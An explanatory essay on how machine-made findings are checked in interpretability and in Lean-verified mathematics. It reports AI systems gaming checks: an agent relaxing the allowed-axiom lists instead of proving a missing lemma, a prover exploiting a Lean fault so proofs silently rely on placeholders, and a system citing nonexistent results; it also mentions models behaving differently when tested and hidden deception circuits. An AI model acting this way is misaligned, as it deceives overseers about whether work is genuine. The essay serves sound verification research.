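# How Other Sciences Check Machine-Made Discoveries, and What Interpretability Can Learn

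## What an interpretability finding claims, and why checking it is hard

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and how it learns, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. To try to work this out, researchers record what happens inside the network, change parts of it, and watch the output. Their explanation might be that some parts detect that a name has occurred twice and others copy the other name.

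An explanation like that is a finding, a claim offered for acceptance, as a theorem or a protein structure is. AI systems now produce all three. Mathematicians and structural biologists have their own methods for deciding which findings to accept. Interpretability is a younger field, and its methods are less settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists evaluation among the most pressing open problems. One well-studied finding shows why checking is difficult.

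### How GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary"

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a tiny language model by present standards. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how it does this. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this pattern, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and its logit was 3.56 higher on average. Most of the experiments measure this gap, called the logit difference.

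The model's components are its attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads and one MLP block. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that position and the earlier ones. It takes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to a running total that later components take as input. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the words with the most weight. An MLP block transforms the information at a single position.

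A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some early heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Four later heads, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use this to reduce the attention that the name mover heads give to "John". The name mover heads, near the end of the network, then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

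The S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated and where it first appeared. The researchers inverted one of these signals while keeping the other, and found that position had more than twice the effect of identity. The word "feature" is meant to describe signals like these. A feature is a direction in a network's activations (the numbers its components output on a given input) that researchers take to represent a concept. They often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a few active directions at a time. Barez and colleagues note that this method can extract millions of features.

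The main experimental tool is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the Mary sentence, then on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names. In a third run, on the Mary sentence again, the researcher replaces one component's output with its output from the unrelated sentence and lets everything downstream compute as usual. If M stands for the logit difference, the component's effect is

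M(ordinary run) − M(patched run).

A large positive effect means that the component carried information the answer depended on. Path patching refines this method by replacing the output only along chosen routes, which can separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. Wang and colleagues removed a component altogether by replacing its output with its average output over sentences with unrelated names. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never otherwise receive, and it gave them noisy results.

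### What it takes to call head 9.9 a name mover

Head 9.9 (the tenth head in the tenth layer, since numbering starts at zero) is one of three name movers. Calling it a name mover involves several claims, and each needs its own test.

1. At the end of the sentence the head attends to the indirect object. Anyone can read this off the attention weights. For the three name movers the average weight on the right name was 0.59.
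2. The head copies the name it attends to. The more weight the name movers put on a name, the more their output raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also fed names straight through the matrices that determine what a head writes, as if it attended to nothing else. The same name came out among the top five words more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.
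3. The copy affects the answer directly. Path patching from the head to the output cut the logit difference sharply.
4. The model depends on the head. Here the test is removal.

The fourth assertion did poorly when tested. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. The researchers identified eight of these and called them backup name movers. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not establish this. Removing the three heads therefore does little damage, even though they carry the name in an undisturbed run. A removal experiment shows how the network works after the removal, which is not quite how the intact network works.

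The claim about the whole circuit has the same problem. Its basic test is faithfulness, a measure of how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is replaced. The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, reaching 87% of its performance. But a cruder circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1, so a circuit with known pieces missing does at least as well on faithfulness alone.

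Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement, completeness. Write F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit and M for the whole model. Removing any subset K of the circuit should reduce F about equally in both, so that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| stays small. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A search for subsets with large gaps found some of up to 3.09, close to the whole original effect, and most of those subsets formed no interpretable group. The researchers also left the MLP blocks largely unexamined, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed.

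Testing a prediction gave better results. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead caused no such rise. This is decent evidence for the general explanation, though the researchers concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing about the circuit. It also provides little evidence about any single head.

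### What agents now do

In 2022 people did all of this. Language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses its own next steps and calls software tools, can now do much of it.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an interpretability agent on Claude Opus 4.1. It starts from a circuit that somebody has already located and studies one component at a time, with 20 example sentences. It can read attention weights, run patching experiments, and use the "logit lens", which shows which words a component's output makes more likely. In each round, the agent analyses the last results, writes down several hypotheses and requests new experiments, with a reason for each. When it stops, it describes the component's role and summarises the evidence. On average, this took 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds.

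In one published run, the agent studied head 9.9 and saw weights above 0.8 on the recipient's name. It proposed five hypotheses, ranging from a rule about verbs of giving to a preference for certain positions. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head is a specialised "human recipient identification" mechanism, which fails to activate for companies or celestial bodies. Intervening on the head lowered the right name's probability by 0.08 to 0.16. The write-up also includes the claim that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of the agent's tools could test.

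The agent's description matches the human account on where the head attends and which name it promotes, but its claim that the head is specialised fails on other text. In the same paper, Haklay and colleagues reproduce a circuit that another group had published for acronyms, and it includes head 9.9 as a "letter mover". When the model has to complete "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer", the head copies the capital O. The agent may have described its own test sentences correctly, but its general claim about the head is wrong. The human label, "name mover", is open to a milder version of the same criticism, because the copying test behind it used only names.

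Other systems take over more of the work. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents that start from a topic, propose hypotheses, run experiments with a library of 32 methods, verify the results and revise. A separate language model reviews the work, while people set the objective and can step in. One of the system's findings is that a single head in Pythia-1B, a small research model, lets the model report what another person believes. Zeroing the head cut accuracy on such questions from 0.86 to 0.34 and left general language ability almost unchanged. This claim has the same form as the one about head 9.9, but it rests on zeroing, the cruder kind of removal. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a similar loop and raises the concern that, with famous examples, an agent may recall a head's published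 role instead of deriving it.

### Why checking falls behind

Even working at a human pace on one task in one small model, Wang and colleagues (2022) lacked time for further checks that they name on two classes of heads. Agents make explanations easy to produce without making the missing checks easy to do.

Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of machine-written explanations, for instance 5%. For a million features, that means 50,000 explanations. At ten minutes each, one person would need over 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Ten minutes is enough to read the evidence for an explanation, but hardly enough to design an experiment that might refute it. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a single model writes all the explanations. A tendency to overgeneralise, as with head 9.9, would show up across the whole batch.

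More reviewers would help only up to a point, because different explanations can fit the same experiments. Barez and colleagues give an example from small, carefully studied networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were inadequate.

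These problems matter more because many researchers want to use the explanations to judge whether a model is safe. In behavioural tests, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly. Such tests can also show that a dangerous capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Examining the model's internals might fill that gap. However, safety teams would most like to establish something like "this model contains no circuit for deception", and the strength of that claim depends on how much of the model the analysis covers. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, the analysis covers 30% of the model's computation and the deception circuit is in the other 70%.

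They also imagine a team that removes a deception circuit and reports success, after which a backup pathway takes over. Much the same thing happened in GPT-2 small in a task involving names, but the researchers noticed at once because the model kept answering "Mary". A behaviour that appears only rarely would give no such signal, so the mistaken report of success would go uncorrected.

### Accepting a finding

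A field's validation regime is the whole procedure by which it decides to accept a finding, covering what gets checked, who checks it and how much effort the checking takes. Delegation means letting a machine do the research while people only set the task and decide what to accept. It saves labour only where deciding takes much less work than doing the research. A false acceptance is a wrong finding that passes the check. The agent's description of head 9.9 would become a false acceptance if a reviewer read the evidence, found it sensible and approved it.

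Regimes differ a great deal between fields, and three questions make them comparable.

1. What exactly does the check cover? Faithfulness covers the model's output on a given set of sentences. It does not touch the English sentence "this head copies names", which is the part that people remember and reuse.
2. What does a check cost compared with producing the finding? A mathematician can hand a formal proof to a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Someone who doubts the account of head 9.9 has to think up new experiments and run them, which is much the same work as producing the account.
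3. Which errors get through, and how often? A check can be quick and exact and still pass one kind of mistake every time. Faithfulness had no objection to a circuit without its backup heads.

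## Machine-found proofs checked in Lean

Mathematicians usually accept a proof once other mathematicians have read it and found no mistake. Lean automates most of this checking. A person or a language model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The rules are the same for both, so mathematicians can accept a machine's proof that nobody has read from end to end.

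### From a statement to an accepted theorem

First, somebody states the theorem in Lean, using new definitions or ones from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. A Lean statement that doesn't match what the mathematician meant is called a misformalisation, and the kernel will not detect it.

The proof comes next. These two lines are a complete Lean theorem from *Comparator*, a page about a checking tool in Reservoir, Lean's package index.

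```lean
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

The first line defines a natural number, `large`, with the value 38. In the second line, `large_lt` is the theorem's name, `37 < large` is its statement, and everything after `:=` is the proof. This proof is a single tactic, `decide`. A tactic is a small program that builds a proof or part of one, and `decide` settles a statement by calculation. Here it works out that 37 is less than 38 and produces a proof term, an expression that contains the full justification.

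The kernel checks only the proof term. In Lean a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel therefore mechanically confirms that the term has the type `37 < large`. If the first line had set `large` to 36, `decide` would have failed with an error.

Research proofs can run to thousands of lines and use much more elaborate tactics. Those tactics can contain bugs, and so can the elaborator, the large part of Lean that turns source text into proof terms. These bugs do no harm as long as the kernel checks the finished term correctly.

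Lean also has a tactic called `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. Mathematicians use it as a placeholder while they sketch a proof, as do some AI systems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that starts from a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. A language model edits the file, Lean compiles it after each turn, and any error message goes back to the model. The system succeeds when the file compiles with no `sorry` left.

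In failed attempts, the system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, which slightly reworded the target and had `sorry` in place of a proof. Instructions in the prompt did not stop this. Other attempts relied on nonexistent results that the system described as established in the literature. A referee would have to notice these gaps in an English proof, but in Lean the unproved lemmas are marked with `sorry`.

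A search for the word is not enough, because the placeholder may sit in some other file that the proof cites. But Lean converts every `sorry` into an axiom named `sorryAx`, an axiom being a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms large_lt` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. An ordinary proof may use three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
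- `Quot.sound`: when objects are grouped into classes, related objects give the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any non-empty collection.

Anything else on the list needs an explanation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the check marks in Lean's editor appear beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`. The guide also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends stricter checks for them.

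### The placeholder audit

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much the axiom list matters. They tested three small language models that specialise in proofs. One of their four benchmarks was PutnamBench, with 659 problems from an undergraduate competition. At first, their software counted a problem as solved if a proof compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. By that standard, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 44 problems, using 128 search-guided attempts at each.

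The researchers then added the axiom command to every compiled proof and ran Lean again. Of the 44 proofs, 19 depended on `sorryAx` and 25 did not. The model had been using a known fault in Lean. When a tactic that searches for useful lemmas failed, it could insert the placeholder without a warning, even if the word "sorry" appeared nowhere in the proof's text.

The false proofs also exaggerated how much the model gained from extra attempts. Without the search procedure, raising the number of attempts from 32 to 128 appeared to increase the number of problems solved from 13 to 18. After the audit, the counts were 9 and 10.

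This error rate is for one model on one benchmark. Bodla and Yang found no such proofs from the other two models, or from DeepSeek's model on the other three benchmarks. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 released proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B for miniF2F, an easier set of competition problems, and found no placeholders. However, eleven of the Kimina proofs relied on the output of compiled code, so Lean's compiler has to be correct as well as its kernel. For a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, the published "proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` still in place. The share of bad proofs can therefore be anywhere from zero to almost half, and an evaluator can't guess it in advance but can measure it with one extra line of code per proof.

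The axiom check works only if the machine under test cannot change it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean. The project listed the axioms that each important theorem was allowed to use, and the build stopped if the axioms actually used differed from that list. An agent once relaxed the allowed lists. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and the project restored the lists and proved the missing lemma. This was the only recorded case, but it shows that an agent with access to the check may change the check instead of fixing the proof.

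### Comparator and independent kernels

Comparator is a tool for exactly this situation. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built it to judge proofs from people or machines that may be trying to cheat. A trusted person writes a challenge file, which holds the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The solver submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Reservoir, Comparator then does the following:

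1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted write access, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs.
2. It exports the compiled results as plain data.
3. It checks that the two statements match, along with every definition they depend on. A solver who quietly redefines "prime number" fails here.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
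5. It replays the whole solution through the kernel from the beginning.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to score AI models on open problems. It also runs the model and Comparator in separate containers without network access, and passes only the solution's source text between them. If the model tampers with its own copy of Lean, the verdict is unaffected.

Comparator cannot check whether an answer is informative. In the original version of the two-line example, the challenge leaves the value of `large` blank for the solver to fill in, and any number above 37 works. Suppose the solver has to complete "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ...", and the expected answer is "true" or "false". The solver can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove the resulting statement in one step. A person or another program has to check such answers.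 Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the problem by asking for a proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

Lean users added these layers of checking as people found ways around the earlier ones. Niels Voss listed the episodes in a discussion among Lean users that Rute started (2025, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*). In 2023 a user constructed a proof of a contradiction that did not show up in the axiom list, which probably led to a tool that replays finished proofs through the kernel. The DeepSeek placeholder fault became known in April 2025, Rute called for a standard checker the next month, and users were discussing the Lean FRO's Comparator by October. In December, Rute still considered Comparator a beta version at best and did not know whether anyone used it.

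Even after Comparator's checks, the kernel itself could be wrong. Comparator can optionally also send the proof to nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The Lean FRO's own benchmark, documented in Reservoir's *lean eval*, uses both kernels. In July 2026 a false proof tested this arrangement.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply this rule: if the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. The conjecture was still open on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholder, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

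The proof exploited a bug in the kernel, so it gave no evidence for or against the conjecture. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the example down to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true, and reported it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept any statement as a theorem. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report and released a corrected version the same day.

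Comparator gave no protection, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges, because it replays proofs through the same kernel. An up-to-date version of nanoda, an independent kernel, would have stopped the proof, because nanoda performs the check that Lean's kernel had left out. An older version let the proof through because of an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which already had a fix. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had carried over that part of the official design. A second kernel helps most when its developers write it independently.

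This false proof got past both kernels because it exploited a separate weakness in each. If the kernels failed at random, a false proof would rarely get past both. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A person or AI model trying to cheat can try publicly reported bugs in old versions, so running the latest version of each kernel matters as much as running two kernels.

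Other bugs turned up in the same weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and which did not affect Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists six fixes for known or possible soundness bugs, which could let a false theorem through. Two of the six, including the one behind the Collatz proof, could make Comparator accept a false proof when it ran without an external kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

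Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the Collatz bug, because the elaborator rejects the faulty input before it reaches the kernel. An honest mistake was therefore very unlikely to produce a false theorem this way. But a false lemma deep inside a long machine-written proof might survive much longer than the three days from publication to patch, because it might not attract experts immediately, as a disproof of a famous conjecture does.

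If someone finds a bug in a proof checker, anyone can run a formal proof again on a corrected version, but there is no comparable way to rerun a referee's judgement. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Their Lean proofs specified version 4.32.0, which still had the Collatz bug. This isn't evidence against the proofs, and anyone who is concerned can run them through a corrected kernel.

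### From eleven years to one day

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the panel reported that it was "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

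Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, and in 2003 he had launched Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof in a form that the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle could check. His team finished in 2014. The formal proof removed the doubt that the referees could not remove, but it took longer to produce than the refereeing had taken. Adams still argued in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that formalisations should be independently audited because they can contain errors too, and used Flyspeck as the example.

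The slow part of Flyspeck was translating mathematics into formal language, which people did themselves. AI systems now do this quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts how about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In 88 hours, the agents produced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. People had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote their paper later the same month.

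The delay between finding a proof and formalizing it was even shorter in October 2026. OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October, and OpenAI had a Lean version by the next day. For the Kepler conjecture, sixteen years passed between the announcement of a proof and a complete formal version. OpenAI published both the local smoothing proof and its Lean version on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

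Checking by the kernel takes up a small part of these times. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* records a test in which one independent kernel checked all of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes. Most of the 17 hours for Navier–Stokes presumably went into writing the formal proof, which machines also do.

Expert refereeing, by contrast, still takes about as much human effort as it did for Hales. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians have found but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in its second round, the organisers ran four systems on ten problems and received 39 solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. Thirty referees graded them, two or three to each solution, so the round needed between 78 and 117 reviews. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

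The referees judged whether an argument was new and well explained and whether its citations were accurate, which Lean cannot do. They could also ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it, and handle problems that are hard to state in Lean. But the organisers have to find that expert time again for every new system they test.

### When failures cost almost nothing

AlphaProof Nexus fails on most of the open problems it attempts. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it on 353 formal statements of open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it proved 9 (2.5%). It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the problems the system failed to solve. It could run for up to 3,000 rounds on each of those, and the researchers call the full search a significant investment.

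The count of nine also slightly overstates what the system solved. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved. For some of the others, the system proved only one part or a variant.

If a colleague sent mathematicians 353 proofs of open problems and 344 were wrong, they would stop reading long before the end. With Lean, they don't have to read the wrong ones. Suppose a machine attempts N problems and solves a fraction p of them, and an expert needs h hours to examine a candidate proof. Without a formal check, experts spend N × h hours. If they examine only what Lean accepts, they spend N × p × h. In the Erdős run, experts had to examine 9 candidates instead of up to 353, and the other 344 took only computer time.

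Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 difficult Erdős problems, with a spending limit of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. A full run costs at most $20,400 per model, and no referee had to spend time on the four models that solved none.

But cheap rejection is only half of what makes a low success rate harmless. The check must also let through very few wrong proofs, and the rarer the successes, the stricter it has to be. Let f be the fraction of failures that pass the check anyway. If every genuine proof also passes, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

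(1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f).

At the Erdős success rate, a check that passed 1% of failures would accept three or four false proofs alongside the nine real ones. At 5%, the false proofs would outnumber the real ones by almost two to one. In the placeholder audit, DeepSeek's model had no genuine proof for 634 of the 659 problems, and the weak check passed a false proof for 19 of those 634. The check passed only 3% of the failures, but 43% of the proofs it accepted were false.

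Lean also rejects work that a mathematician would accept. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it formally, especially when the argument uses standard results that are not yet in Mathlib. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed. These false rejections waste good ideas, but they do not lead mathematicians to accept false theorems.

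After Lean accepted the proofs, experts at Google DeepMind still checked that the Lean statement of each solved Erdős problem matched the original question. The 44 OEIS results are those that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproved.

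## What people must still check in a machine-checked proof

After Lean's kernel accepts a proof, someone still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and whether the result is new, important or enlightening.

### Erdős Problem 978

As originally worded, Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k, with whole-number coefficients and no simpler factors, takes (k − 2)-power-free values f(n) for infinitely many n. A number is (k − 2)-power-free if no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it.

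Take k = 5, so that the question is about cubes, and try

f(n) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) + 8.

Any five consecutive whole numbers include two consecutive even numbers, one of them a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 8. Every value of f is therefore divisible by 8, which is 2³, so no value is cube-free. This makes the answer to the literal question no, but for a reason unrelated to what Erdős wanted to know. A mathematician would set such polynomials aside without comment, but a Lean statement has to exclude them explicitly. Otherwise a machine could refute the literal version in a few lines and the kernel would correctly accept the refutation, but the real problem would still be open.

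*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reports that several attempts to formalise the problem led to a better wording. The new version requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p there is at least one n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n). The polynomial above fails the condition on primes.

Formal Conjectures is an open repository of Lean statements, many of them unsolved problems. Its maintainers sort misformalisations into three levels by where the error comes from. They have classified 291 cases that contributors fixed.

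| Level | What is wrong | Fixed cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version differs from it | 252 | "All coefficients are odd" also covers the zero coefficients above the polynomial's degree |
| Underspecified | The informal statement is accurate but leaves out a detail | 23 | A question meant for large N becomes a claim about every N from 1 up, which fails at N = 1 |
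| Source | The informal statement is not what its author intended | 16 | Erdős gave a condition as "at most ℵ₀" in one paper and without the "at most" in another |

The fix for the odd coefficients shows how small these errors can be. The first line below is the faulty condition and the second is the corrected one.

```lean
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and all the coefficients above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial meets the faulty condition that every coefficient is odd, so any theorem with this assumption is vacuously true.

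Translation errors make up 87% of the fixed cases, and a careful reader can find them by comparing the two texts. The others are harder to find for a Lean expert from another field, who may not know what the specialists take for granted.

### How often the statement is wrong

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* that by 2 October 2026 the Formal Conjectures repository held 3,604 formalised statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The ratio of about one fix to seven statements is not an error rate, because some statements needed several fixes and an unknown number of errors remain.

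Browning and colleagues' own project gives a cleaner rate. Over ten months, they wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from a leading pure mathematics journal. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each statement in depth. The team then ran three AI audits on every file, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked the findings. The audits found mistakes that the human reviewers had missed in the formalisations of 11 of the 50 papers.

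In another seven papers, the published theorem itself was false as printed because an assumption was missing. Nearly all of these slips were trivial. For instance, one inequality cannot hold when a certain quantity equals 1, because its logarithm is then 0, but a human reader supplies the missing condition without noticing.

A 22% error rate after expert review is high, especially since the team started with the easiest statements to formalise. They fixed all the errors they found before release and know of no others.

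Older benchmarks were treated less carefully. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes an audit of five widely used sets, which together contain about ten thousand problems. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. In 398 of these, a machine could certify the fault, for example by proving that a statement is false or that its assumptions can never all hold. The rest are warnings that a person has to check. Many of them involve Lean's arithmetic conventions, under which subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and dividing by zero gives 0.

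Correcting the faults raised some AI provers' scores and lowered others. Provers had lost points on false statements, which they could never have proved, and gained undeserved points on statements that were too weak. Only the statements that are too weak lead to false acceptances. Firsching and colleagues audited a fixed sample of 100 statements from their repository, none of them open problems, and found 14 that did not match their source. Seven were still valid problems and no easier than intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than the original claim.

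AlphaProof Nexus has a 2.5% success rate on the Erdős statements. If even 3% of such statements were too weak, and the system proved all of those as well, more than half its successes would not solve the intended problems. The repository's maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind prover, on their statements. Consistent with this concern, they find that its proofs and disproofs mostly reveal misformalisations.

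An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a warning. The maintainers also ask contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition. If a definition of "prime" includes 9, an attempt to prove that 9 is not prime will fail before anyone uses the definition in a conjecture.

### Why a statement is quicker to read than a proof

A reader of a formal proof needs to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. The proof may contain thousands of intermediate lemmas, but nobody has to check whether they mean what their names suggest, because a badly stated lemma doesn't invalidate a final theorem that the kernel accepts.

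*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares the size of the proofs and the statements for the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the files with the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. One result is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when a group can be recovered from an algebra built out of it. Its statement is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

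But people qualified to check these statements may be hard to find. The statement files introduce 218 new definitions, though they might have used more of Mathlib's, which the Lean community has already reviewed. The file for a result about lattices defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP. Checking the Connes statement requires someone who knows von Neumann algebras and can read Lean. A result on Ramsey numbers, by contrast, needs only three new definitions.

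### Is it new?

Even a faithful statement may have been proved before. Firsching and colleagues also chose a fixed set of 100 open problems. They have since reclassified 17 as solved, and for three of those 17 the answer was already in the literature.

A valid proof can still leave people with a lot of work. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes one such case, a problem about which factorials divide which others. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem was vaguely worded, and participants in an online forum decided that the proof settled only one reading of it. They agreed on what Erdős had probably meant, and two days later Barreto had a proof of that version.

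One participant then searched for earlier solutions and found none. But Carl Pomerance, who had published on closely related questions, thought his older method would give a similar result, and wrote a note showing that it did. The theorem was new but close to known work. The only proof at the time was a Lean file, so Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to turn it into ordinary mathematical writing and checked the result by hand.

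### The unit distance digest

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the maximum growing more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε above zero. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample.

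In a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) give a shorter and somewhat more general proof, followed by their reflections. They explain the construction as an extension of Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of ever larger number systems, each with many elements of length 1, and projected them onto the plane.

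The model's proof was valid but more complicated than necessary. It balanced a large set of primes against one another, and Will Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough. The group also traced the main ingredients to earlier papers in number theory and calculated one explicit exponent, about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The conjecture is false, but this version of the construction exceeds the conjectured bound only very slightly.

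None of this was needed to establish that the theorem is true. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the proof, says it did not take him long to convince himself it was correct. *Beyond the Library*, a paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, later reported a formal version (2026) that runs to 14,831 lines, although the theorem can be stated in one sentence. The formal version assumes two older results without proving them.

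Thomas Bloom asks in his part of the companion paper whether the proof has taught mathematicians anything about the problem, and his answer is a qualified yes. Deep number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but the counterexample brought none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. He says people missed the counterexample because finding it required someone to try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with a generalisation that looked unpromising, and know the right part of number theory.

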